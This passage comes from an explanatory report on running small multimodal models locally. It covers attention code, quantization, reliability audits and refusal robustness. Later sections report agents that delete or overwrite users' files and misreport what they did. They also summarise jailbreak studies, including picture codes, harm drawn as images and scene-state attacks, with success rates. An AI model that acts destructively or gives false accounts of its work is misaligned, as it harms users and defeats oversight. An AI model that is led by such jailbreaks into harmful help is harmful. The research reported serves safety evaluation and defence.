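Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, looked at token probabilities instead of the text. They ran each prompt 50 times alongside other random questions, on three Nvidia cards and a Huawei chip. Three of the four main models accept images, but all the prompts were text. About 90% of the probabilities they tracked moved by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% moved by as much as 5%. The large changes were in tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8. The pattern was almost the same for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12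 billion parameters, so small models are no noisier per token. They may still change their answers more often if they are less certain.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies varying batch size as the main reason that online services give different answers to the same question even with greedy decoding. A service groups requests that arrive together, and the size of the group affects the order in which numbers are added. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* recounts the lab's best-known test, in which 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. A person running one request at a time at home avoids this problem and will normally get the same answer to the same question on the same machine and software. The variation returns if several programs share a local server. OpenBMB's example server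 command for MiniCPM-V 4.6 turns on continuous batching, which combines requests as they come in.

### Installation errors and silent bugs

The `flash_attn` package is awkward to install. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *How to Install Flash-Attention* lists support for Nvidia's Ampere, Ada and Hopper cards on Linux, experimental support on Windows and none on macOS. The usual installation command compiles the package on the user's machine, which can take more than two hours. Prebuilt versions exist, but each works with only one combination of software versions. The example in *flash attn setup*, a guide from the Quebec AI institute Mila, requires CUDA 12.6 (Nvidia's software for running programs on its cards), PyTorch 2.7 and Python 3.12.

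Published installation instructions go out of date quickly. Microsoft lists `flash_attn` 2.7.4 with PyTorch 2.6.0 for Phi-4-multimodal, but someone who updates PyTorch to fix a security hole may have to find or compile a matching build of `flash_attn`. SDPA avoids this problem because it comes with PyTorch.

Advice for one model can also be wrong for another. Microsoft tells owners of older cards to use eager, but a comment in OpenBMB's sample code for MiniCPM-V 4.5 reads "sdpa or flash_attention_2, no eager", without explanation. That sample uses SDPA, which is the sensible first choice for most home users.

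Installation failures are at least obvious. In *Detected version 0.0.0. Error*, the1Domo described trying to use Phi-4-multimodal with a Tesla P40, a card older than Ampere, and repeatedly getting an error that listed flash attention as "version 0.0.0", which normally means the package isn't installed. Microsoft replied that it had not tested the P40 but that the eager method might work.

Faults in the attention mask are harder to notice. The mask is a grid that marks which tokens each token can use, and it normally stops a token from using later ones. Comments in Microsoft's code describe a fault in `flash_attn` versions before 2.1. If a program added several new tokens to a conversation already in memory, the package aligned the mask with the start of the conversation instead of the end. With 100 tokens in memory and five new ones, the last new token could use only the first five tokens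 instead of all 105. The model would still have answered fluently, but without access to most of the conversation.

Microsoft's code checks the version and works around the fault. It also works around a bug in PyTorch 2.1.2, in which one SDPA routine mishandled some inputs if a program supplied its own mask. When a program processes prompts of different lengths together, it pads the shorter ones with dummy tokens, which will influence the answer unless the flash attention code excludes them.

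Low precision causes more trouble in training than in answering questions. *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (2026) compares attention routines on eight sets of inputs from a training run. With SDPA's flash attention routine, the median error in one of the gradients (the values used to adjust the weights) was about 2.2 times the size of the gradient itself. With the SDPA fallback that stores the full table, it was below 0.4%. This matters to people who retrain a model at home, but it doesn't mean that a finished model's answers have errors nearly as large.

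### What Apple, AMD and phone chips use

The `flash_attn` package requires Nvidia's CUDA or AMD's equivalent, ROCm, according to its official PyPI page, *flash attn*. It therefore cannot run on Apple computers or phones, but the block method isn't tied to Nvidia.

Apple computers can use PyTorch's SDPA, Apple's own MLX library, or llama.cpp, which has its own flash attention code for Apple, Nvidia and other graphics chips. Ollama builds on llama.cpp, so its users get this code too. On phones, an app usually includes llama.cpp or a runtime from the chip's maker. OpenBMB supplies code for running MiniCPM-V 4.6 on iOS, Android and HarmonyOS.

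AMD's version of the package has at times trailed Nvidia's. According to a comment in Microsoft's code, it was still older than 2.1, the release that corrected the mask. For the neural processors in AMD's recent laptop chips, *Programming AMD XDNA NPUs with Open-source Compiler Tools* (2026) describes a flash attention routine that spreads the blocks across the processor's small computing units. In *ZYFA*, Anthony, Bikshandi and colleagues (2026) wrote an 8-bit version for AMD's data-centre chips. They point out that 8-bit numbers come in two variants, in which the same bits stand for values that differ by a factor of two. A program that confused the variants would get every such number wrong.

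A model tested on an Nvidia card uses different attention code on a phone, so the developer needs to test it again there.

### Is it a safety risk, and how can a user test a switch?

Flash attention doesn't give a model's uploader any way to run code. CVE-2026-4372 involved the attention setting only as a means of making Transformers download and run code. Installing the flash attention package requires the same trust as installing any other Python software.

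The remaining risk is to reliability. Rounding mostly changes the output when two continuations have almost equal probability, so if turning flash attention on or off changes the dose that a model reads from a medicine label, the model was probably close to guessing under both settings. Rounding could also turn a borderline refusal into an answer, or the reverse.

A mask fault is more dangerous because it can change answers that the model should be sure of. A user or developer can tell the two apart with a small test:

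1. Collect 50 or so prompts and images from the intended use. Include a long document, a conversation with several turns and, if the app groups requests, a batch of prompts with different lengths, because mask and padding faults appear only in such cases.
2. Keep everything else the same, including the model's version, the software and the image size. Fix the date as well. The chat template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, and Cooper and colleagues found that running a test across midnight could make up to 37.6% of problems come out differently.
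3. Use greedy decoding and send one request at a time, except in the batch test. Run the old setting twice to confirm that it repeats itself.
4. Save the probabilities of the top few tokens at each step along with the text. Transformers and vLLM can both return them.
5. Switch the attention setting, run the prompts again and find the first token that differs in each answer. Ignore the scores after that point, because the two runs are then continuing different texts.

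Comparing token scores as well as text catches changes that haven't yet altered a word and helps distinguish rounding differences from bugs. In Cooper and colleagues' 16-bit runs, the top token where answers diverged was typically about 13% more probable than the runner-up. If the new setting overturns a choice that was several times more probable than the next, or shifts the scores a lot from the first token on, a bug is a more likely cause than rounding.

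When two settings disagree, either could be wrong, because eager attention rounds too. A 32-bit run is a better reference, and it is practical for small models. VisionPsy-Nano's 460 million parameters take up 1.8 GB at 32 bits, although Phi-4-multimodal's take up 22.4 GB. The reference run should use eager or SDPA, because the `flash_attn` package works in 16 bits or fewer. An app developer should also score both settings on the task itself, such as the share of receipt totals the model reads correctly, because two differently worded captions can both be right.

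## How reliable are these models once compressed for a phone or laptop?

Some small vision-language models score just as well on benchmarks when their language model is stored at 4 bits, and others lose a few per cent, but one very small model lost up to 16%. Very small models also make mistakes at full precision that larger ones make less often, and the device affects how much of a picture the model gets and how long the user waits. Much of this doesn't show up in benchmark averages, so anyone who depends on the answers should test the exact file on the exact device.

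### What rounding does to each part of a model

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a fixed set of values. Four bits allow 16 values, so if they run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3. Eight bits allow 256 values over the same range, so the steps are 17 times finer and the same weight becomes 0.341. The network adds up thousands of products of weights and inputs, and many of the rounding errors cancel because some weights round up and others round down.

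One unusually large weight can make rounding less accurate for the rest of its group. If a group includes a weight of 3.5, the 16 values available in 4 bits must be about 0.5 apart to cover the range, so 0.34 is rounded to 0.5. Runtimes limit this error by giving each small group of weights its own scale. NF4, a 4-bit format, also spaces its 16 values more closely near zero, where most weights lie.

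Rounding the weights of a vision-language model has different effects on accuracy and memory in each of its three parts. Errors in the image encoder distort the vectors that describe the picture, and the language model usually has no access to the pixels to correct them. The projector also processes every image vector, but compressing it saves little memory. In LLaVA-OV-0.5B, it has 1.8 million of the model's roughly one billion parameters, so cutting it from 16 bits per parameter to 8 saves less than 2 MB. Compressing the language model usually saves the most memory because it has most of the parameters, but it runs again for every token, so its errors can build up over a long answer.

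### What holds at 4 bits

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Small VLM Quantization*, rounded the parts of each model separately. They ran five models of 1 to 3.6 billion parameters on two small Nvidia computers for robots and cameras, the Jetson Orin NX with 16 GB of memory and the Jetson AGX Orin with 64 GB. They scored the models on the MME benchmark, which has two yes-or-no questions about each picture and gives extra credit when both answers are right. The maximum score is 2,800, and random answers would average 1,050.

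The comparison covered six settings, including a baseline with everything at 16 bits. The table shows the baseline scores on the NX board and how much each kind of rounding changed them.

| Setting | Qwen3-VL-2B | DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | PaliGemma2-3B | LLaVA-OV-0.5B | Kosmos-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at 16 bits | 2,022 | 1,911 | 1,661 | 1,362 | 662 |
| Language model at 4 bits | +2.8% | +2.2% | −3.7% | −16.2% | −1.6% |
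| Projector at 8 bits | −1.6% | +0.3% | +0.2% | −0.1% | +0.3% |
| Language model at 4, projector at 8 | +1.2% | +2.2% | −3.7% | −16.5% | −1.3% |
| Encoder at 8 bits | −2.4% | −0.7% | +0.4% | +0.5% | +0.6% |
| Language model at 4, encoder at 8 | +0.4% | +1.7% | −4.3% | −15.6% | −0.9% |

Rounding the image encoder or the projector to 8 bits changed total scores by less than 3% on either board. Changes that small are hard to tell from noise, because Qwen3-VL-2B scored 1.9% lower on the AGX than on the NX even without rounding. Shin and colleagues didn't test the encoder or projector at 4 bits. They expected these parts to suffer more from lost information.

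LLaVA-OV-0.5B was the only model that clearly got worse when its language model was rounded to 4 bits. Its score fell 16% on the NX and 11% on the AGX. Its lead over random answers shrank much more, from 312 points to 92 on the NX. Kosmos-2.5 hardly changed, but it scored below random answers in every setting, so its stability is weak evidence that it tolerates rounding.

Shin and colleagues conclude that a language model's design matters more than its size. They report that the two models that improved are mixture-of-experts models, while the two that lost the most, PaliGemma2-3B and LLaVA-OV-0.5B, are dense, meaning that they use all their weights for every token. The evidence for this conclusion is thin. Their list of components describes the language model in Qwen3-VL-2B as "Dense/MoE", and if it is dense, only one mixture-of-experts model supports the conclusion. They also tested only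 one language model with fewer than 800 million parameters, so they can't rule out that very small models are harmed more by 4-bit compression. It is safer to conclude that a good 4-bit result for one model is weak evidence of how another will perform.

Compression to 8 bits looks safer. *Phase Matters* (2026) compares a 16-bit version of FastVLM-0.5B on a phone chip's main processor with an 8-bit version on its neural processor, a unit built for AI arithmetic. The 8-bit version's caption score was 0.4 points lower over 500 pictures. Its accuracy on 200 questions was 0.3% lower, a difference of less than one question, but a test that short could miss a real drop of a point or two.

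Some tasks are more sensitive to compression than a benchmark total suggests. *ASENA* (2026) describes a model that steers a walking robot by choosing waypoints. With the language model at 8 bits and the image encoder at 16, the first waypoint matched in 91% of cases and the whole route in 83%. Both figures were lower when the encoder was also at 8 bits. The encoder has only 415 million parameters, so keeping it at 16 bits uses about 0.4 GB more memory, which may be worthwhile when small visual errors matter.

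### A small model that agreed visible things were missing

Some failures of small models aren't caused by rounding. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) compared SmolVLM2-500M, a half-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face running at 16 bits, with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B running in 4-bit NF4. Each model answered 2,000 questions about pictures from the VQAv2 dataset and captioned 2,000 pictures from the COCO dataset. Both ran on an Nvidia RTX 5090, a high-end home graphics card.

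The overall scores were close, 70.0% for SmolVLM2 and 73.3% for Qwen. But a caption counted as correct if it shared one content word with the reference caption. Erol acknowledges that this test is too lenient to show that the two models caption equally well.

Erol then took up to 100 items per set that both models had answered correctly and asked four kinds of follow-up question. The last two kinds include the model's own earlier, correct answer.

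| Follow-up question | Correct if the reply | SmolVLM2, VQAv2 | Qwen, VQAv2 | SmolVLM2, COCO | Qwen, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What isn't in this image? | Leaves out the earlier answer | 94% | 47% | 100% | 97% |
| Name something absent | Leaves out the earlier answer | 99% | 56% | 100% | 99% |
| Is it true that [earlier answer] isn't shown? | Has "no" near the start | 2% | 49% | 0% | 86% |
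| The answer isn't [earlier answer]. What is it? | Has a different word | 39% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When asked to confirm that a visible object was absent, SmolVLM2 wrongly agreed in all 100 COCO trials, while Qwen did so in 14. An app that asks such a model to confirm that no obstacle is on the stairs could get a "yes" whatever the picture shows. Asking what is on the stairs would be safer, since SmolVLM2 handled open-ended questions well.

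Erol suggests that SmolVLM2 answers as if the word "not" weren't there. The model may instead say "yes" to most yes-or-no questions. The audit can't distinguish these explanations because it has no matching questions whose correct answer is "yes". Some of the questions were also odd because the earlier answer could be a number or a whole caption instead of the name of an object, which may be why Qwen scored only 49% on VQAv2.

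The fourth question is a poor test of reliability because the model is told that a correct answer is wrong and gets credit for changing it. Qwen's 100% therefore means that it abandoned a correct answer every time. Erol reports that follow-up questions lowered SmolVLM2's score by 12.5 percentage points more than Qwen's. Without the fourth question, that gap falls to 6.5 points, all of which comes from the third.

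SmolVLM2 ran at 16 bits, so 4-bit rounding caused none of its errors. They can't be attributed to size alone either, because the two models also differ in design and training.

### Invented content and misplaced confidence

Erol used GPT-4o to sort 100 failures per model from each set into categories. One category, the audit's closest measure of invention, held answers that fit the type of scene but not the actual picture. It accounted for 11 of Qwen's 100 failures on VQAv2 and three of SmolVLM2's, but none of either model's sampled caption failures. Missing a prominent object accounted for 41 of SmolVLM2's 100 caption failures and 16 of Qwen's.

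This suggests that the larger model fills gaps with plausible guesses while the small one leaves things out, but the evidence is weak. GPT-4o saw only text, so it couldn't check whether an object was in the picture. Some reasonable answers were also counted as failures. When asked whether some boats were seaworthy, Qwen replied that this couldn't be determined from the picture, and its answer was marked wrong because the reference answer was "yes".

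How often a model invents facts, such as the name of a plant or a building, depends more clearly on its size. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes an open-weight model that runs its middle layers three times for every token. In a research version with an adjustable number of passes, extra passes improved scores on tests that require searching through long documents, but not on knowledge tests, including two about pictures, SimpleVQA and WorldVQA. The company concludes that a model's knowledge depends mostly on its total number of parameters. This implies that a half-billion-parameter model has little relevant knowledge when a user asks it to identify a pill or a mushroom, even if it answers fluently.

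An app could hide answers the model is unsure of if the model's confidence matched its accuracy, a property called calibration. Erol measures confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's tokens. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, that is the cube root of 0.432, or 0.76. Erol then groups the answers by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size.

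| | VQAv2 | COCO captions |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM2-500M | 0.228 (too confident) | 0.431 (not confident enough) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 4-bit | 0.443 (too confident) | 0.087 (slightly too confident) |

SmolVLM2's confidence is somewhat useful for identifying correct answers to questions. The 144 answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 were 72% correct, compared with 48% for all 2,000. But that threshold would have rejected every caption, although 92% of the captions counted as correct, so developers need to set a separate threshold for each task.

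Qwen answered 55.6% of the questions correctly, with an average confidence of 0.999. Its confidence on the captions averaged 0.998. Erol acknowledges that the figure for the questions may be an artefact of short answers. The figure for the captions is stranger, because a picture can be captioned in many ways and no single wording should be nearly certain. Some generation settings sharpen the probabilities before a program reads them, which could produce such numbers. Whatever the cause, a developer who reads confidence scores this way can't use them to catch mistakes.

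### Blurred photographs, small print and speech

Erol also blurred 100 pictures that both models had got right, and each model then got three wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 16 bits scored 97% on both the sharp and the blurred versions, which Erol took as a sign that 4-bit rounding makes a model more sensitive to blur. The way the pictures were chosen explains the result better. The 4-bit copy scored 100% on the sharp pictures because the set included only pictures it had got right, and on the blurred ones it scored the same as the 16-bit copy.

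The evidence on model size is no stronger. The score of a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen fell from 81% to 77%, a difference of four pictures. The audit shows that mild blur does limited harm on easy pictures, but not whether model size or rounding makes the harm worse. Poor light adds noise and weakens contrast, so a blur test doesn't measure its effects.

For small print, shrinking the image is often a bigger danger than compressing the model. If an app shrinks an A4 page to fit one of Phi-4-multimodal's 448-pixel squares, the page gets 1.5 pixels per millimetre. Lowercase letters such as x are about 1.8 mm high in ten-point type, so they become less than three pixels tall, too small to read. Using eight squares from top to bottom makes the same letters about 22 pixels tall, but increases the page from 256 tokens to about 12,300.

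A speech model can score well and still make serious errors. The usual measure, word error rate, is the number of words the model gets wrong, adds or leaves out, divided by the number of words spoken. Mishearing "fifty milligrams" as "fifteen milligrams" therefore counts the same as mishearing "a" as "the". An average over many speakers can also hide failures on particular accents, a weakness Microsoft acknowledges in its speech recognition.

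### What the device changes

Memory is the first limit. Shin and colleagues had to drop the smallest Jetson board, the Orin Nano, because it repeatedly ran out of memory. The quantization library they used, bitsandbytes, needs extra room while it converts the weights, so a model that would fit once converted may still fail to load. Conversations also use more memory as they grow. Inkling 2 Mini accepts up to a million tokens, but a Mac with 32 GB may not have enough memory for that many, according to *Компания Thinking Machines Lab выпустила ИИ-модель Inkling 2 Mini*, a report on the Belarusian technology site kv.by.

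Rounding can also slow a model down. These are Shin and colleagues' measurements on the NX board.

| Model | Memory, language model at 16 → 4 bits | Time per token, language model at 16 → 4 bits | Time per image, encoder at 16 → 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 4.06 → 2.13 GB | 111 → 173 ms | 395 → 684 ms |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 5.85 → 3.13 GB | 166 → 183 ms | 312 → 1,204 ms |
| LLaVA-OV-0.5B | 1.89 → 1.43 GB | 97 → 144 ms | 720 → 1,879 ms |

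At 4 bits, a 100-token answer from Qwen3-VL-2B takes about 17 seconds instead of 11, because the library has to expand the weights before using them. Four of the five models use an image encoder from the SigLIP family, and at 8 bits those encoders ran 1.7 to 4.7 times slower across the two boards. For PaliGemma2, 8-bit rounding saves about 0.4 GB but adds 0.9 seconds to every image. Its accuracy didn't fall, so testing accuracy alone would miss the slowdown.

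Quantization doesn't always cause this slowdown. Shin and colleagues tested only one library on one generation of Nvidia chips. *ASENA* used different software and a newer Jetson board, and 8-bit rounding combined with a smaller vocabulary cut the model's total computing time from 2,806 to 877 ms. On Snapdragon phone chips, *Phase Matters* found that the neural processor ran image encoders 20 to 45 times faster than the main processor and 1.7 to 6.9 times faster than the graphics unit. Phone developers therefore have a strong reason to use the neural processor, but they need to check the model's answers on it, not just on a desktop.

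A more powerful board isn't always faster. Qwen3-VL-2B took 111 ms per token on the NX but 136 ms on the AGX, which has twice the memory speed. Published speeds can also be theoretical. Thinking Machines Lab's speed chart assumes memory that delivers 614 GB a second. At 16 bits, Inkling 2 Mini reads about 10.8 GB of weights per token, which gives a ceiling of 57 tokens a second. The same calculation for Qwen3-VL-2B on the NX gives a ceiling of 25 to 30 tokens a second, but Shin and colleagues measured nine.

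Heat can reduce speed further. Qwen3-VL-2B used 55% more energy on the NX at 4 bits, nearly matching the increase in time per token, so the board drew roughly the same power for longer. Phones have no fan and slow their chips when hot, so the speed in the first minute may not last. A slower chip does the same arithmetic, but an app with a time limit may cut an answer short or skip video frames.

The runtime also affects a model's answers. Two runtimes may resize the same image differently or apply different chat templates, and changing the attention method can alter a few words of the answer.

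### When the model can change files

Mistakes do more harm when a model acts on its own. Inkling 2 Mini, which accepts images and text, has 26.4 billion parameters, of which 3.4 billion are active at each step. It is larger than most of the models discussed here, and its weights take up about 20 GB, so it needs a well-equipped laptop or desktop. Thinking Machines Lab promotes it for agent work, partly because search and other tools can make up for the facts it lacks.

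According to kv.by, the company also warns that when the model runs as an agent, it may delete or overwrite files without confirmation, misreport what it has done, and get stuck in loops, especially while debugging code. The company recommends running the agent in a sandbox, asking the user to confirm steps that may be irreversible, and limiting its tokens and steps. A false report makes the user less likely to notice that a file was deleted and restore it from a backup.

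Kv.by gives no rate for these failures. Larger models can fail too. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI's model deleted users' files in "a handful" of cases while running with full access and no sandbox. The model tried to redefine a variable that holds the location of the user's home folder and accidentally wiped the folder. OpenAI found that instructions to be especially persistent made destructive actions more likely.

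*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 public reports of agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, across 13 agent frameworks. These reports can't give a failure rate because they leave out sessions that went well. They suggest that the damage happens because agents get little information about what their commands do to the disk and users have too little control over those effects. Constant permission requests are a poor remedy on their own because they burden the user and interrupt the agent's work. The paper argues that the file system should track and limit the changes an agent makes. That would help a small local model as much as a large one because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement or honesty.

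### Testing the file and device that people will use

Benchmark scores on a model's page often come from a different version of the model than the one people run. Thinking Machines Lab trained most of Inkling 2 Mini's weights in a 4-bit format called NVFP4, but llama.cpp needs a GGUF file. The 4-bit version in Unsloth's *Inkling-2-Mini-GGUF*, for example, rounds the weights differently, so the lab's scores don't directly apply to it.

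Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. When Shin and colleagues compressed LLaVA-OV-0.5B's language model to 4 bits, its perception score fell by 20% on the NX while its reasoning score rose by 15%. The reasoning score was still below what random answers would average, so the gain means little, but it made the total look better than the perception score. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, Inkling 2 Mini resolved 48.2% of the tasks, but that score doesn't measure what else the agent did to the disk while it worked.

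A better test is for a developer to run the same 200 real photographs or recordings through the 16-bit model on a computer and the compressed file on the phone, then count how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Suppose 12 correct answers became wrong and three wrong answers became correct. If compression were equally likely to break an answer or fix one, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 4% of the time, so the compressed file is probably worse. A split of eight to five would be very weak evidence of harm. The developer should keep a copy of the exact file tested, along with the separate encoder file if the app uses llama.cpp.

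The test photographs should include dim, tilted and blurred ones like those users will take, and all should be the size the app passes to the model. Yes-or-no questions should come in pairs, one about something in the picture and one about something that isn't there, so that a model that always says "yes" gets half of them wrong. Repeating some questions with a blank image shows whether the model is using the picture. An answer that stays the same is probably based on what such pictures usually show.

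Testing speed and memory takes a longer run, and twenty minutes of continuous use will show whether the phone slows down or closes the app. To test an agent, the developer can set up a folder of dummy files, record a checksum (a short code that changes if the file does) for each, let the agent work, and then check the folder against the checksums and the agent's account of what it did. This catches both unwanted deletions and false reports.

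A model that makes no mistakes on 200 receipts could still have a true error rate of about 1.5%, or one receipt in 67, so when an error could hurt someone, a person has to check the original.

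## Do small multimodal models refuse harmful requests and ignore hostile images?

Popular small models refuse most harmful requests that are typed plainly, but they comply far more often when someone disguises the request or attaches a picture to it. In a 2026 test of 11 vision-language models that can run locally, harmful requests succeeded 32% of the time when the harmful content was in the picture and 47% when it was in the typed text. Refusals offer little protection against instructions hidden in an image, because these may ask for something harmless in itself, such as forwarding a message.

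### How a model learns to refuse

A model trained only to predict text will continue a harmful request as readily as any other request. Developers train models to refuse in a later stage, and Microsoft used three common methods for Phi-4-multimodal. Supervised fine-tuning uses examples of harmful requests paired with refusals, and adjusts the model's weights until it gives similar replies. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of replies to the same request, and makes the better reply more probable relative to the worse one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a second model on people's ratings to score replies, then trains the first model to produce replies that score highly.

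All three methods only change how probable each reply is. The model doesn't check requests against a list of forbidden topics, so it may answer a request that looks unlike its training examples. Microsoft started with English text, machine-translated it into other languages, and used a speech synthesizer to make spoken examples. It built separate sets for images. In the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025), Microsoft acknowledges that the audio examples contain no sounds other than voices and no jailbreaks designed for audio. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give an answer it was trained to refuse.

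Small models may learn to refuse less thoroughly than large ones. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that developers of small models tend to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness. Many small models are also made by removing parts of a larger model or training a small one to imitate it, and either process may weaken refusals. More training doesn't always help. To the researchers' surprise, models that had supervised fine-tuning usually resisted attacks 10–40% better than their counterparts trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). The effect of preference training probably depends on whether the preferred replies were chosen for caution or helpfulness.

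### Typed requests

As a baseline for text, Yi, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behind the Tip of Efficiency*, tested 13 language models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. They measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden answer. When they asked harmful questions directly, the rate was around 10% or lower for models from the Llama, Phi, MiniCPM and Qwen families. TinyLlama and two other compact models had higher rates.

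Jailbreaks were much more effective. Yi and colleagues published detailed figures for four of the most affected models. Two attack methods succeeded 20% and 30% of the time against Phi-3.5-mini, 38% and 64% against a small MiniCPM, 72% and 40% against TinyLlama, and 80% and 76% against a 3-billion-parameter Qwen. One of these methods needs access to the model's weights, which is an obstacle with a commercial service but not with an open-weight model.

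Wang and colleagues tested 63 models of up to 7 billion parameters with eight attack methods and 70 harmful questions. Thirty of the models had an average attack success rate above 40%, and 24 answered more than half of the harmful questions when asked directly. This looks much worse than Yi and colleagues' 10%, but the larger sample includes models from early 2023, such as Databricks' Dolly, which probably had little refusal training. Wang and colleagues also list Qwen among the more resistant families, but the Qwen model that Yi and colleagues tested was the easiest of their four to break. A model can resist one method and fail against another, so an average depends heavily on which attacks the researchers chose.

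Model size is a weak predictor of failure. Yi and colleagues found a slight tendency for larger models to refuse more, which was clearer under jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues found little correlation and attributed the differences mainly to training data and techniques. For example, TinyLlama has about as many parameters as the smallest Llama 3.2 but answered far more harmful questions.

Tests of newer models often leave out the small ones. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) tested four generations of Google's Gemma with a program that automatically evolves attacks. Attacks succeeded 21.3% of the time against Gemma 1, 19.0% against Gemma 2, 33.7% against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4. Gemma 3 was the first generation to accept images, and Mitra suggests this change may have disturbed its refusals, though other changes in training could explain the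 rise. The models also grew with each generation, from 7 billion to 31 billion parameters, so the study can't separate the effect of generation from that of size. Mitra did not test the phone-sized versions of Gemma 4.

Mitra's paper also shows why readers should check how a study defines success. Its first version counted every reply that wasn't a refusal, which gave a success rate of 33.9% for Gemma 4. The revised version counts only non-refusals that are also harmful, which lowers the rate to 12.3%. A larger model rechecked 46 of the replies labeled harmful and agreed with only 34 of those labels.

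### Requests that arrive with a picture

The best evidence on small vision-language models comes from *Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026), a set of 100,440 harmful image-question pairs in ten languages. In about half, the harmful content is in the image and the question is mild; in the rest, the question is openly harmful and the image is related but harmless. GPT-5 judged the models' replies and agreed with human reviewers on 93% of those the reviewers checked. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over the model sizes tested.

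| Model | Parameters (billions) | Harm in the picture, no words | Harm in words drawn as a picture | Picture and words together | Harm in the typed question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 18% | 26% | 33% | 31% |
| InternVL3.5 | 8 | 17% | 35% | 38% | 50% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 11 | 19% | 22% | 27% | 23% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 8 | 30% | 47% | 53% | 68% |
| Qwen2-VL | 2 and 7 | 21% | 44% | 47% | 70% |
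| Qwen2.5-VL | 3 and 7 | 23% | 42% | 47% | 55% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2, 4 and 8 | 20% | 32% | 36% | 33% |

Pictures without words were the least effective, but this may be partly because a model can't give harmful help with a picture it doesn't understand. Shi and colleagues make the same point about languages. In one of their cases, a model gave dangerous help in English but misread the Arabic version of the picture and gave an off-topic reply, which counted as safe.

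The figures for typed questions are more worrying because they are far above the 10% that Yi and colleagues found for direct questions in some of the same model families. An attached picture may weaken refusals even when it is harmless, and Shi and colleagues found in a separate experiment that these pictures affect whether a model refuses. The two studies also used different questions, languages and judges. Language alone doesn't explain the gap, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL complied with 61% of the openly harmful questions in English.

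Within the Qwen-VL family, newer and larger models did better. The average attack success rate fell from 53.8% for Qwen2-VL to 46.5% for Qwen2.5-VL and 31.3% for Qwen3-VL. In the Qwen2.5 generation, it was 54.8% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 38.2% for the 7-billion one. Openly harmful typed questions succeeded against Qwen3-VL 24% of the time in English and Chinese but 36% in the other eight languages. A developer who tests refusals only in English will therefore overestimate the model's safety in those eight languages.

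Llama 3.2 Vision had the lowest attack success rate, but it also refused 6–7% of harmless requests, compared with about 1% for MiniCPM-V 4.5. Part of Llama's advantage may come from general caution. Qwen3-VL refused less than 2% of harmless requests and still resisted attacks much better than MiniCPM, which suggests that developers can make a model more resistant to attacks without making it refuse many harmless requests.

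Some pictures can lead models to give harmful help even when the accompanying text contains no harmful words. In *Reading Scene States*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) showed models a picture of a situation and asked a question about it that never mentioned the harmful aim. The attack success rate was 45.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 58.9% for InternVL3.5-8B and 64.0% for MiniCPM-V 4.5. Commercial models had similar rates, with 45.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 54.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 66.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. An attack counted as successful if the reply scored at least 3 out of 10 for harmfulness, so the rates include fairly mild replies. The test used only 75 distinct situations and included no model below 8 billion parameters.

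### Is the picture really the weak point?

Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues made the most direct comparison between text and image attacks in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They built four attacks that hide a harmful request in pictures, along with a text-only version of each, and concluded that safety training on text does not automatically carry over to images. In their best-known result, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave full harmful answers to 40.9% of requests in a picture code, compared with 10.7% in the equivalent text code.

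Their other results are more mixed. Picture attacks did better than their text versions in 11 of the 23 comparisons possible from the figures. Picture riddles always did worse than text riddles, partly because models misunderstood them. So pictures offer another way around refusals, but they don't consistently work better than text. The smallest model attacked was the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, so the study gives no attack rates for small models.

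The lay summary of *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* reports that Haiku refused the text version 89% of the time, but that figure includes every failed attack, even those in which the model misunderstood the request or gave an incomplete answer. Small models misunderstand pictures more often, so their apparent resistance could shrink as their vision improves.

The 40.9% is the share of requests for which the picture code worked on Haiku at least once in five tries. With a single try, the share was 15.1%. The higher figure is more relevant to a downloaded model, because nobody limits the number of tries.

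A model can recognise danger and still fail to refuse. Azulay and colleagues examined the internal signals of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and found the dangerous meaning in its later processing even when the visible objects were harmless. They suggest that the model may work out the meaning too late for its refusal to take effect, but call this preliminary. *V-DEAL* (2026) reports a similar failure with video in models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters. Giving InternVL3.5-8B eight examples and an instruction to summarise the video and weigh it together with the text cut the attack success rate from 49.1% to 0.08%. This suggests that the model had the information it needed but didn't use it. Such an instruction could also make a model refuse harmless videos, and Shi and colleagues found that other added instructions helped little or made things worse.

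*The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) reports that refusals depend on how a program attaches an image and on irrelevant properties of the image, so a refusal rate measured in one runtime may not hold in another.

### What the makers measured

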